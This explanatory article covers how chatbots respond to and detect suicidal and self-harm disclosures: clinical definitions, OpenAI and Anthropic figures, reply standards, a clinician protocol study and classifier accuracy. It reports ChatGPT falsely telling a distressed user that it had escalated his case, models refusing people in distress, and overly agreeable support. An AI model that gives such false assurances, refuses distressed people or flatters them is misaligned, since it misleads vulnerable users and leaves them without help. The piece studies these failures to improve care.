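# How general-purpose chatbots handle suicidal and self-harm disclosures, and why such conversations are often left out of analysis

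## Suicidal disclosures and the chatbots that receive them

A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a conversational AI product built for any task, from homework to computer code. Some users write, openly or indirectly, that they are thinking of suicide or have hurt themselves. Such a message is called a disclosure. The companies did not design these products as health services, but they have to decide how the model should respond, when it should direct the user to human help, and whether anyone at the company should ever read the exchange. Researchers who study how people use chatbots must also decide whether to keep these conversations in their data. Some have left them out, while others have published counts and test results drawn from them.

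### What the clinical terms mean

Clinicians use narrower terms than "suicidal" because the word is too broad to act on. *Suicidal Behavior* (Moutier, 2025), an entry in the MSD Manuals for health professionals, defines suicidal ideation as thinking about, considering or planning suicide, and suicidal intent as the intention to end one's life. It defines a suicide attempt as a nonfatal, potentially injurious act against oneself with an intent to die. *Definitions*, from the US public health agency CDC, uses almost the same wording and adds that an attempt might not result in injury.

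Suicidal ideation ranges from passive to active. Passive ideation is a wish to be dead, or not to wake up, without thoughts of killing oneself. Active ideation is thinking about killing oneself, and it becomes more serious as the person considers a method, then intends to act, then has a plan. Clinicians ask about both plan and intent because a person can have a detailed plan without intending to carry it out, or intend to die without having a plan.

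Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberate injury to oneself without intent to die, and Moutier does not count it as suicidal behaviour. *A meta-analysis of co-occurrence of non-suicidal self-injury and suicide attempt* describes it as a way of regulating emotion and enduring life, not a less lethal kind of attempt. The paper also cites research that ranks a history of self-injury among the most consistent predictors of later suicidal behaviour. Moutier advises clinicians to ask about suicidal intent when they first see someone who self-injures, and to keep asking. A chatbot can therefore respond wrongly by treating self-injury either as a suicide attempt or as harmless.

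In the United States in 2023, according to estimates Moutier gives, 12.8 million people seriously thought about suicide, 3.7 million made a plan, 1.5 million attempted suicide and 49,000 died. That is about one death for every 260 people with serious thoughts. An emergency response would be wrong for most of these people, and clinicians rely heavily on plan and intent to judge who needs help immediately. Passive ideation still deserves attention because studies link it to attempts, and there is little evidence that it is much milder than active ideation.

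Clinicians do not use these terms uniformly, though. In *Beliefs about and approaches to youth suicide risk screening and triage*, a study of primary-care staff, many participants said that they decided whether to assess a young patient further based on whether ideation was "active", but they defined the word differently. Some meant having a plan, some meant recent thoughts, and others meant thoughts of killing oneself as opposed to thoughts of death. Researchers are also inconsistent. *Psychological, social, and neurobiological correlates of non-suicidal self-injury and suicidal behavior* notes that some studies separate self-injury from attempts by intent, while others use questionnaires that may not capture intent at all. This review also classes ideation as "suicidal behaviour", which Moutier does not. The same ambiguity carries over when a developer writes "active suicidal ideation"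 into a labelling guide, so two companies' counts may differ only because they interpret the term differently.

### How many people disclose

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which also reports scores for how well the company's models replied. OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

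Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* reported that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, a number it attributed to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. At 0.15% of users, that is 1.2 million people a week, the same figure the Australian Psychological Society gave.

The percentage of users and the percentage of messages measure different things. A user counts once for the week, however many of their messages concerned suicide. Most people who disclose also write about other things, which lowers the share of messages. Suppose 10,000 people send 50 messages each in a week. At OpenAI's rates, 15 of those people and 250 of the 500,000 messages would count. The message figure also includes implicit signs and ideation without a plan, so some of the 250 would come from people outside the 15, and dividing 250 by 15 would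 overstate how many such messages each of the 15 sent.

A weekly rate also cannot be multiplied by 52 to give a yearly one, because many of the same people may return from week to week. We cannot tell from the 0.15% figure whether ChatGPT's users are at more or less risk than other people, because the American estimates above cover a whole year and include people who told no one, whereas OpenAI's figure covers one week and only what people typed.

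OpenAI warned that such conversations are so uncommon that small differences in method can change the reported numbers significantly, and that its estimates "may change materially" as definitions, methods and users' behaviour change. When real cases are very rare, a system that catches most of them will also produce many false flags, even if it wrongly flags only a small share of other conversations. OpenAI compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company gave no margin of error for the 0.15%, which is better read as an order of magnitude, roughly a million people a week, than as a count.

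Newer figures are scarce. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) raised its count of weekly users to more than 900 million but gave no new rate. In August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculated its figure of 1.35 million people a week by applying the October 2025 rate to the larger audience. The increase therefore reflects ChatGPT's growth and is not evidence that disclosure has become more common among its users.

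The nearest equivalent from Anthropic, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), classed 131,484 of about 4.5 million conversations, or 2.9%, as "affective", meaning that the person came for advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or roleplay out of an emotional or psychological need. These included suicidal disclosures, since the company reported that Claude often pushed back in counselling chats when people expressed suicidal or self-injurious intentions, but it did not count them separately. It also counted conversations, not users or messages, so readers cannot compare 2.9% with 0.15% to learn which product receives more disclosures.

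### Why people tell a chatbot

Many people now seek emotional support from software. NPR cited a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which three in ten US adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for mental health. It also cited a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* that put the figure for teenagers and young adults at up to one in five. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that many people feel they cannot turn to each other because they believe they are a burden. A chatbot is available at any hour, costs nothing and does not judge. Some people confide only in a chatbot. The woman at the centre of NPR's report, who later died by suicide, had told ChatGPT what she had not told her therapist, parents or closest friend.

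Secrecy seems to matter to younger users as well. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports on a survey by the psychologist Mitch Prinstein of more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one US state. More than half already used chatbots, and roughly two to four in every classroom would rather interact with an AI than with another child. Prinstein said they used chatbots for reasons they would not share with parents or teachers. The survey covered chatbot use in general and did not measure how many of these children disclosed suicidal thoughts.

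Fear of being reported to a parent, a school or the police may be part of that wish. This is plausible, because a teacher or therapist who hears of a suicide plan may have to tell someone, but Prinstein's remark does not single it out and Wright's account does not include it. The evidence for availability, cost and freedom from judgement as motives is mostly expert opinion. Anthropic found in its own data that Claude resisted users in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, and similarly suggested that this may let people raise painful subjects without fear of judgement. The company added that so little resistance could also accustom people to a kind of unconditional support that human relationships rarely give.

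### The layers of a chatbot product

Several parts of a chatbot system produce what a distressed user sees. The innermost is the trained model. Anthropic describes shaping Claude's behaviour through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers. The company defines what is appropriate partly from human feedback and partly from data it generates to express the character it wants Claude to have. Some referrals to human help come from the model's training. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom.

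A chatbot combines a model with a system prompt, instructions that the company places before every conversation. Anthropic publishes its system prompt, which includes guidance on sensitive subjects. A developer can rewrite a system prompt without retraining the model, which makes it the quickest part of the chatbot to correct and the easiest to leave out of a test.

The classifier is a separate, smaller model that scans the conversation and flags possible risk. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, it flags personal disclosures as well as other cases covered by Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm, such as users who want to help someone else and fiction with significant themes of suicide. A flag there means that crisis resources might be useful, not necessarily that the user is suicidal. Detection can also change which model answers, as with the router described by OpenAI (2025),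 which redirects sensitive conversations as they happen. More recently, OpenAI has added safety summaries, which are short notes that give the model relevant context.

When Anthropic's classifier flags a conversation, the interface shows a crisis banner with helpline contacts for the user's region. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the company does not send the conversation to the helpline, and the banner comes from "a separate detection system, not from Claude directly". A user can therefore receive a good reply without a banner, or a poor reply with one.

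Human review is the outermost layer, and most conversations never reach it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, not signs of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a newer system for adults who choose to enrol. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the person they nominated, and encourages them to get in touch themselves. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the situation. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief notice that self-harm came up, without any of the chat. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. It is unclear whether reviewers can manage this, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside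 the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group unable to keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

The model does not control these outer layers and can describe them wrongly. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts of a man whom ChatGPT had drawn into a long delusional episode. When the man asked to report what had happened, ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation inside OpenAI and that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, calls these false promises. Suicide was not the central issue in this case, but the same error after a suicidal disclosure could leave someone waiting for help that nobody had sent.

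Researchers often test models through a programming interface, the channel that software developers use, and so may bypass the consumer product's system prompt, classifier, banner and reviewers. Anthropic runs its own suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. That is a sensible way to study a model, but it does not measure everything a user of Claude.ai would encounter. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested the product itself and found that Claude offered an option to call or text 988 directly from the platform, which a test of text replies alone would have missed.

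Bare-model tests still matter. A banner does not undo a harmful reply beneath it. Other companies also build products on the same models, sometimes with none of the outer layers, so their users may be interacting with little more than the bare model.

### What a crisis worker has that a chatbot lacks

Even when every layer works, a text chatbot has less information about the user than a person would. It cannot see the user or the room, hear their tone of voice, or observe signs of injury or intoxication, and it cannot tell what a long silence means. A telephone counsellor cannot see the caller either, but can hear them and notice when they stop answering.

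The chatbot also usually does not know where the person is. Anthropic's product uses location to choose which country's helplines to display, but this is much less precise than the address an ambulance would need. Helplines are also limited, since callers may stay anonymous. Still, a responder who believes that someone is in immediate and serious danger can break confidentiality to involve others, generally after trying to work with the caller first.

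A chatbot also cannot stay in contact the way a crisis worker can. It answers when the user writes, and if the user closes the window, it ordinarily has no way to find out what happened next. Trusted Contact partly addresses this by bringing in a friend or relative, but only for people who set it up beforehand. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs a human who is trained in assessing suicide risk and has the tools to get them into care. ChatGPT had recommended 988 to the woman in NPR's report, but it is unclear whether she called.

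## What a good reply should contain

A chatbot cannot do a crisis worker's job, but it still has to answer the message. Its developer needs to decide what counts as a good answer before training begins, because people will rate replies against that standard during training and tests will score them against it afterwards. Without a standard, raters may reward a reply for sounding kind or for closing the subject quickly. A useful standard divides the reply into parts that someone can check separately, as the benchmark DistressBench does with its seven dimensions.

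### The written rules

Under Anthropic's short public protocol, Claude should respond with empathy, refer the person to trained people, encourage them to contact people they trust, and not offer diagnosis or therapy. The company puts the detail in Claude's system prompt. The 1 September version, on Anthropic's page *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), lists coping techniques that Claude should not suggest.

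The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, covers self-harm in two passages with different levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). One bans the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm and requires it to convey that people and resources can help. This passage has "root" authority, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can override it. The other gives advice on tone and on not abandoning the conversation. It has only "user" authority, so a business or a user can override it. A business could therefore use an OpenAI model in a product that gives a referral and stops there, but not in one that encourages self-harm.

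OpenAI has since reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) attributes the change to models' need for good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for foreseeable consequences, while care includes attending to people's circumstances and following relevant professional norms. In a reply to a suicidal disclosure, harm minimisation mostly affects what the model withholds, while care mostly affects how it treats the person.

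Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new editions and judged them similar in practice, with the red lines unchanged. That judgment covers the Spec as a whole, so the wording on self-harm may still have changed since 2025. OpenAI also revised the Spec in August 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) published a response protocol in *Risk and Refusal* that they developed with clinician co-authors, one of whom has more than 16 years' experience in inpatient care and crisis helplines. The protocol is a set of instructions for a language model, with different replies for three levels of concern: crisis, elevated and standard.

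### The parts of a reply

The reply should first show that the model has understood the disclosure. People often only hint at their risk. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should give the same supportive response when context strongly suggests that someone's life is at risk, even if they have not mentioned suicide. When Goel and colleagues scored replies, they counted the risk as recognised only if the reply named it, and a helpline number alone was not enough. Anthropic also says that Claude should not attach a diagnosis, including "depression", that the person has not brought up. Claude can still say that it is worried about the person's safety.

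Next, the model should ask about safety in plain words. Under the clinicians' protocol, if someone shows warning signs without clear danger, the model asks a gentle, direct question, such as whether they have had thoughts of ending their life. In a crisis, the model ends its reply by asking whether the person is safe right now and can contact one of the supports it has mentioned.

The companies have been more hesitant to have their chatbots ask about suicide. In April 2026, Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 instructed it to "avoid asking safety assessment questions" in a suspected crisis and to express concern and offer resources instead (*System Prompts*, 2026). By September, the wellbeing rules for Fable 5.1 no longer included that line, but Anthropic had not replaced it with an instruction to ask. OpenAI's 2025 passages encourage the model to explore what the person is experiencing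 but do not instruct it to ask about suicide, and OpenAI's sample reply to a user who discloses suicidal thoughts contains no question.

Clinical research gives little support to the common fear that asking people about suicide could plant the idea. In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2005, Madelyn Gould and colleagues randomly assigned classes at six New York high schools, with 2,342 students in total, to a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, 4.7% of the students who had seen the questions reported suicidal thoughts since the first survey, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among students who had attempted suicide before, those who had seen the questions appeared less suicidal than those who had not. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of adults and adolescents in *Psychological Medicine* in 2014, and none had found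 a statistically significant increase in suicidal ideation after people were asked.

The school trial is relevant to chatbots because the students answered a written survey, so the result did not depend on a skilled interviewer. But it did not test a chatbot, and a school can send a counsellor to a student who answers yes. I think the evidence supports asking the question, but not running a formal risk assessment whose result the chatbot cannot act on. Anthropic may have had such assessments in mind in April.

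Warmth is difficult to get right because agreeing with people feels kind. A reply can call it understandable that someone feels overwhelmed without calling it understandable that they want to die. A reply can also err by dismissing the person's feelings. OpenAI warns against unrealistic reassurance and against pretending to know what the person is going through, and its examples of bad replies include a cheerful reminder that life has much to offer. Under the clinicians' protocol, the model should also avoid arguing people out of their feelings.

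Anthropic also tells Claude not to reflect painful feelings back in a way that amplifies them, and not to tell people that self-harm helps, even when they say so themselves. Some people do injure themselves to manage emotion, so a flat denial would sound false, but Claude can still acknowledge that the person was looking for relief. Similarly, when someone has had a bad experience with crisis services, Anthropic wants Claude to accept that it went badly without predicting that all future help will go the same way.

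The reply should try to bring in someone who can be physically present, to lower the immediate danger. The clinicians' crisis instructions tell people to call emergency services or go to an emergency room if they might act, and to reach a trusted person who can be with them. Clinicians also try to put distance between a person and anything they might use to hurt themselves, a practice called means restriction. Anthropic allows Claude to discuss this but bars it from naming any method, even to advise what to move out of reach. Claude could still ask in general terms whether anything nearby worries the person, and whether someone else could take it away.

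Coping exercises belong in replies to less urgent disclosures. The clinicians' protocol rules them out in a crisis and permits one brief exercise at the elevated level. Anthropic excludes any technique that uses pain or discomfort, or that imitates self-harm, because it believes such substitutes reinforce the pattern.

The companies largely agree on withholding dangerous information. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to comply when someone writes that they want to hurt themselves, and to acknowledge their feelings instead. Anthropic's prompt also covers less obvious cases. If someone mentions distress and then asks for a fact they could use for self-harm, Claude should address the distress and leave the question unanswered. This rule will leave some people with innocent reasons without an answer. A student who asks about suicide in a purely factual context can still get an answer, followed by a short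 note offering help in finding support.

Every set of rules then requires the model to direct the person to human help, but the rules differ on what it may promise. Anthropic forbids categorical claims about whether a helpline is confidential or will involve the authorities, since this varies. OpenAI's sample reply and the clinicians' protocol both describe the American line as confidential, although the protocol's safety rules forbid promising confidentiality. Anthropic's rule is more accurate, since helpline confidentiality has limits. The protocol also forbids any claim that the model has alerted or will alert someone. ChatGPT falsely made such a claim in the case Adler analysed.

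The principles in OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* call for extra care when teenagers bring up self-harm or make requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles.

Finally, the model should stay in the conversation. OpenAI put this most firmly in 2025, writing that the model should "never change or quit the conversation". Anthropic designs Claude to remain supportive. Under a general rule in the Fable 5.1 prompt, however, Claude should respect users' indications that they are ready to stop and not ask them to stay. The rule makes sense for ordinary chats, where pleading with people to stay would be manipulative. But a crisis worker whose caller wanted to hang up would usually try to find out first whether the caller was safe. The wellbeing section of the prompt makes no exception for users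 in crisis, and a developer should add one.

### One disclosure, three replies

Suppose someone has been chatting about a hard month at work and then writes that some nights they wish they would not wake up. This is passive ideation, with no mention of a plan or intention to act.

A bare refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" avoids giving out dangerous information, which the person had not asked for. They may conclude that they have broken a rule by mentioning how they feel.

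A warm reply can still lack a referral and any question about whether the person is in danger, for example, "That sounds exhausting, and I'm so glad you told me. You can talk to me any time, day or night." The only support offered here is more conversation with the chatbot. Many people would prefer this reply, and a rater without a written standard might give it full marks.

A reply that meets the standard could be: "I'm glad you told me, and I'm sorry the nights have been this hard. When you wish you wouldn't wake up, do you also have thoughts of killing yourself? If you think you might act on them, please call emergency services now. In the US you can call or text 988 at any hour, and if you're somewhere else, I can help you find a crisis line. Is there someone who could be with you tonight? We can keep talking about what this month has been like."

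The clinicians' protocol would probably treat this message as a crisis, because it assigns any expressed thought of wanting to die to its top level. That threshold is low, since few people with such thoughts are in immediate danger. The word "if" keeps the emergency advice proportionate. A developer who followed the crisis instructions strictly might drop the last sentence, because at that level the reply should do little more than connect the person with human help.

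### Refer at once, or stay and talk

People who agree on most of these parts can still disagree about how much the chatbot should say. On one view, it should decline the subject, give a helpline number and stop. A general-purpose chatbot has no clinical training or supervisor, and it cannot check on the person the next day. Each sentence is another chance to misjudge the risk, recommend a service that does not exist or agree with a despairing belief. Clinicians can approve a fixed reply once, so that every user gets the same safe text. A long, comforting conversation might also make calling a human seem less necessary. The clinicians' protocol is partly in line with this view, since its crisis reply is "a brief safety bridge to real human help, not counselling", of under about 150 words.

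The opposing view is that refusing to discuss a disclosure usually withholds no dangerous information, because the person hasn't asked for any. A refusal may also end the only conversation in which the person has been honest, which for the woman in NPR's report was with ChatGPT. In a 2025 paper cited by Goel and colleagues, Ni and Yang call the damage a sudden refusal can do "abrupt refusal secondary harm." Someone who feels dismissed may also be less willing to follow a referral.

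Anthropic and OpenAI both favour continuing the conversation and including a referral in the reply. Anthropic's protocol cites crisis-intervention practice, in which reducing isolation and making sure people feel heard help stabilise a crisis. In October 2025 OpenAI described ChatGPT as a supportive space that can guide people toward friends, family or a professional. One of the bad replies to a suicidal disclosure in its 2025 Spec is a statement that the model is not a therapist, followed by a hotline number.

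Much of the disagreement goes away once a developer separates refusing to give information from refusing to talk. Nobody in this dispute wants the model to supply methods. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether a model that keeps talking will do so safely, which is an empirical question.

### Testing whether engagement is safer

Goel and colleagues tested this on eight models, most of them small. They used three sets of social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm: 1,504 from a Reddit support forum, 1,500 from a collection for detecting self-harm, and 243 from X. Each model answered every post under four conditions. In the baseline, the model had only a general instruction to be helpful and empathetic. In the others, it also received labels describing the risk in the post, the clinicians' protocol, or both. For the Reddit posts, a classifier assigned labels for themes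 such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. For the other posts, the labels indicated only that human annotators had found self-harm.

Two copies of another model, GPT-5-nano, then judged the replies with no information about which model or condition had produced them. One checked for refusals, which included replies that only referred the person to someone else or offered only generic sympathy. The other applied a rubric of 29 yes-or-no items covering inattention to the person's distress, bias, inaccurate information, uncritical agreement and overconfidence. A reply counted as risky if the judge flagged even one item.

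The results for the Reddit posts, as percentages of replies, were:

| Model | Refused, baseline | Risky, baseline | Risky, with labels | Risky, with protocol | Risky, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3 | 39.4 | 56.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.7 | 63.9 | 62.6 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5 | 49.3 | 59.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
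| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 55.5 | 71.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.9 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.4 | 17.8 | 18.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Few of the models refused often, but most gave many risky replies. MedGemma, Google's medical model, almost never refused and had the highest baseline risk. Its main fault was inattention, meaning it answered the post but missed or mishandled the signs of danger.

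On the Reddit posts, telling the models about the risk made them more likely to engage but did not make them safer. Llama's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its risky replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Risk rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none. The prompt may partly explain this, because it told models not to mention the labels, which may have led some to avoid mentioning suicide. Results on the other two sets of posts were mixed. MedGemma's risk fell from 45.8% to 26.1% on the self-harm collection. On the posts from X, Gemma-3-27B's replies became more attentive, but their rate of inaccurate information, including irrelevant support services and inappropriate advice to escalate, rose from 13.6% to 63.2%.

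The clinicians' protocol worked far better. On its own it significantly reduced risk in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and together with the labels it did so in all 24. It also reduced refusals in the models that had refused most. One of the two exceptions was Gemini on the posts from X, where risk fell only from 16.9% to 16.5% until the model also received the label. Without a label, the models had to choose the level of concern themselves, and Gemini may have too often chosen "standard", the level at which models were instructed not to raise suicide unless the post called for it.

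These numbers probably overstate how well the protocol works. Several researchers wrote both the protocol and the rubric, so the instructions cover much of what the judge looked for. The crisis replies are also short, which leaves less room for mistakes. The posts were written for other people on social media, each model answered only once, and a language model's score doesn't measure whether a suicidal person would have felt helped. Even so, a fall from around half of replies to a few per cent is large, and a developer can get it by changing the instructions.

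Goel and colleagues also examined six of the models whose internal workings are open to researchers. Using examples that excluded suicide and self-harm, they identified a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In Phi-4-mini and Llama, the two models that refused most, the same pattern predicted which suicidal disclosures the model would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its scores for explicit refusals ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The other four models refused too rarely to test this well, and in one of them, gpt-oss-20b, the pattern did no better than chance on one dataset. This suggests that some models refuse people in distress partly through the same mechanism that makes them reject dangerous requests, though it does not prove that they misclassify the disclosures as dangerous requests.

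The researchers then suppressed this pattern in Phi-4-mini and Llama, using sets of posts in which refusals were deliberately over-represented. Explicit refusals nearly disappeared, but the share of risky replies rose in five of six comparisons and stayed level in the sixth. On the Reddit posts, it rose from 44.7% to 71.4% in Phi-4-mini and from 48.2% to 71.9% in Llama. Both models also became less likely to name the risk of suicide. Suppression is also unsuitable as a fix for products because it stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests.

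The protocol weakened the same pattern, but this does not explain most of its benefit. When the researchers restored the pattern in Phi-4-mini and left the protocol in place, refusals on the Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, yet only 3.7% of replies were risky. In Llama, restoring the pattern did not bring the refusals back. The protocol also changed what the models wrote when they engaged, which suppressing refusal could not do. A developer who tracked only the refusal rate would have mistaken the models with suppressed refusal for an improvement.

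## Detecting a disclosure

Goel and colleagues gave some of their models a label describing the risk in each post. Messages to a live chatbot come without such labels, so the product depends partly on a classifier to detect disclosures.

### From a score to an action

A classifier takes a message, often with the conversation before it, and scores how likely the message is to belong to a category. OpenAI's moderation service, which outside developers can use to check text, returns a self-harm score and a yes-or-no flag. Other classifiers are small language models that output "safe" or "unsafe", and the developer can use the probability of "unsafe" as the score.

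The developer then chooses a threshold, the score at which the product responds. A message that scores 0.6 would trigger a banner if the threshold were 0.5, but not if it were 0.8. Lowering the threshold catches more disclosures but also flags more harmless messages. A product can use several thresholds with one classifier, such as a low one for a banner and a higher one for human review.

Sensitivity is the share of true disclosures that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of all other messages that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged messages that are true disclosures, and it depends on how common disclosures are as well as on the classifier.

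Anthropic's classifier is also designed to detect fiction centred on suicide and users worried about someone else, so showing the banner to a novelist is not an error by the company's definition. This broad scope means the classifier does not have to distinguish a character's views from the author's, but a count of its flags would overstate the number of users at risk. Anthropic says it regularly evaluates these systems, but neither its protocol nor its description of the classifier gives a sensitivity or specificity.

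OpenAI also runs classifiers on ChatGPT's replies and blocks replies that break its safety rules, with stronger protections for minors and people who are not logged in. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that some replies that should have been blocked had got through, usually because the classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and said that it was tuning the thresholds. Lowering a threshold catches dangerous exchanges that scored just below it, but a threshold low enough to catch one that scored near zero would also flag a great deal of ordinary conversation.

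### Why most flags can be wrong

Take an illustrative million messages, of which 0.05%, the share OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, are true disclosures. That makes 500 disclosures and 999,500 other messages. A classifier with 95% sensitivity flags 475 of the disclosures and misses 25. The number of false flags depends on its specificity:

| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
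|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| 99.9% | 475 | about 1,000 | 32% |
| 99.95% | 475 | about 500 | 49% |

In general, with prevalence meaning the share of messages that are disclosures:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Better sensitivity barely changes the share of flags that are correct. At 99% specificity, even if a classifier caught all 500 disclosures, only 4.8% of its flags would be real disclosures, because the false flags come from the enormous number of other messages. OpenAI accepts some false flags to catch a useful share of real cases.

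At 99% specificity, the product shows about 21 unnecessary banners for each correct one. That is tolerable for a banner, because someone who does not need the helpline number can ignore it, but people may learn to overlook a banner that appears too often.

If the same classifier triggered calls to the police, officers would visit 21 people who had disclosed nothing for every one who had. Even at 99.9% specificity, there would be about two mistaken visits for each correct one. Many of the correct visits would be to people who had passive suicidal thoughts and were in no immediate danger. A visit can frighten someone and reveal a private conversation to the people they live with. In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

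A second check makes stronger action more defensible. Suppose a reviewer with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity examines all 10,470 flags from the first row. About 451 true disclosures and 100 false flags remain, so 82% of the remaining flags are correct, but the reviewer misses another 24 people. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because a dark joke wrongly flagged by the first may also be flagged by the second.

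Figures from a real product show the same pattern. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automated results, and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six, or 1%. An LLM judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, so its specificity was 99.2% but five of its 11 flags were wrong. Six cases are too few to establish its sensitivity, which could plausibly be as low as 54%.

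The judge was used to audit Ash's safety classifier. It flagged 800 of 20,000 conversations, 456 of which the classifier had also flagged. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. The classifier therefore caught at most 85% of the genuine cases the judge flagged, assuming all 456 were genuine. Ash's conversational model had still given crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases, which is a good reason not to rely on the classifier alone.

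### One self-harm label or clinical categories

General content filters are designed to detect text that breaks a policy, and a disclosure often doesn't break one. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents one such filter and examines its errors on five benchmarks. On one benchmark, the messages it wrongly passed as safe were first-person accounts of injury or past self-harm. *GLiGuard* calls these errors defensible because the writers were describing their lives, not asking for dangerous instructions. That is reasonable for a content filter, but a product trying to offer help may need to detect these same messages.

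*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares general filters with one built for mental-health crises by the researchers' employer, the health company Verily. On 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises, Verily's filter had 99.0% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity, while OpenAI's had 41.9% and 99.9%. This test put OpenAI's filter at a disadvantage because the crises included abuse, neglect and psychosis, which it does not fully cover. On 794 messages from a collection about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's filter had 88.2% sensitivity and Verily's had 98.2%.

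The researchers also projected that if 2% of messages were crises, 89.5% of OpenAI's flags on the simulated set would be correct, compared with 71.6% of Verily's, although OpenAI's filter missed more than half the crises. At the 0.05% rate in the worked example, only about 6% of Verily's flags would be correct. A developer choosing between such filters first has to decide what a flag will trigger.

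A single self-harm label also gives little guidance on how to respond. For *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), a psychiatrist who co-wrote the paper sorted 516 posts from a Reddit suicide forum into four levels. "Indicator" covers mentions of suicide with no personal risk, where having resources available is enough. "Ideation" covers passive thoughts or serious distress and calls for engagement, safety planning and follow-up. "Behavior" covers active thoughts with signs such as access to means and calls for prompt evaluation. "Attempt" covers a past or imminent attempt and is an emergency.

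OpenAI's moderation service was good at separating posts at the two lower severity levels from those at the two higher ones, scoring 0.860 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. When it had to tell all four levels apart, its average F1 fell to 0.395, and it placed too many posts in the most severe level. A language model whose prompt defined the four levels in clinical terms reached 0.562 without extra training, but the psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote the prompt, which gave the model an advantage. Every post came from a suicide forum, so the test measures how well a system grades severity, not whether it can find a disclosure among ordinary chats.

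Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026), in *MindGuard*, took a simpler approach at the health company Sword Health, working with psychologists to define three categories: safe, self-harm, and harm to others. The categories separate kinds of risk that place different duties on a clinician, but they do not grade severity. "Safe" includes depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma, and metaphors such as drowning in work. In the training data, it even included passive ideation when the person had strong protection against acting on it. The protocol of Goel and colleagues treats any expressed wish to die as a crisis, so the two systems would classify such a person differently.

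To train MindGuard, the team had one language model play patients from about 300 scenarios while others played the therapist. The model that played the patients also labelled the resulting 5,812 patient messages. For the test set, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled 1,134 of their messages from 67 conversations. They labelled only 3.7% of the messages unsafe, about half of them for self-harm.

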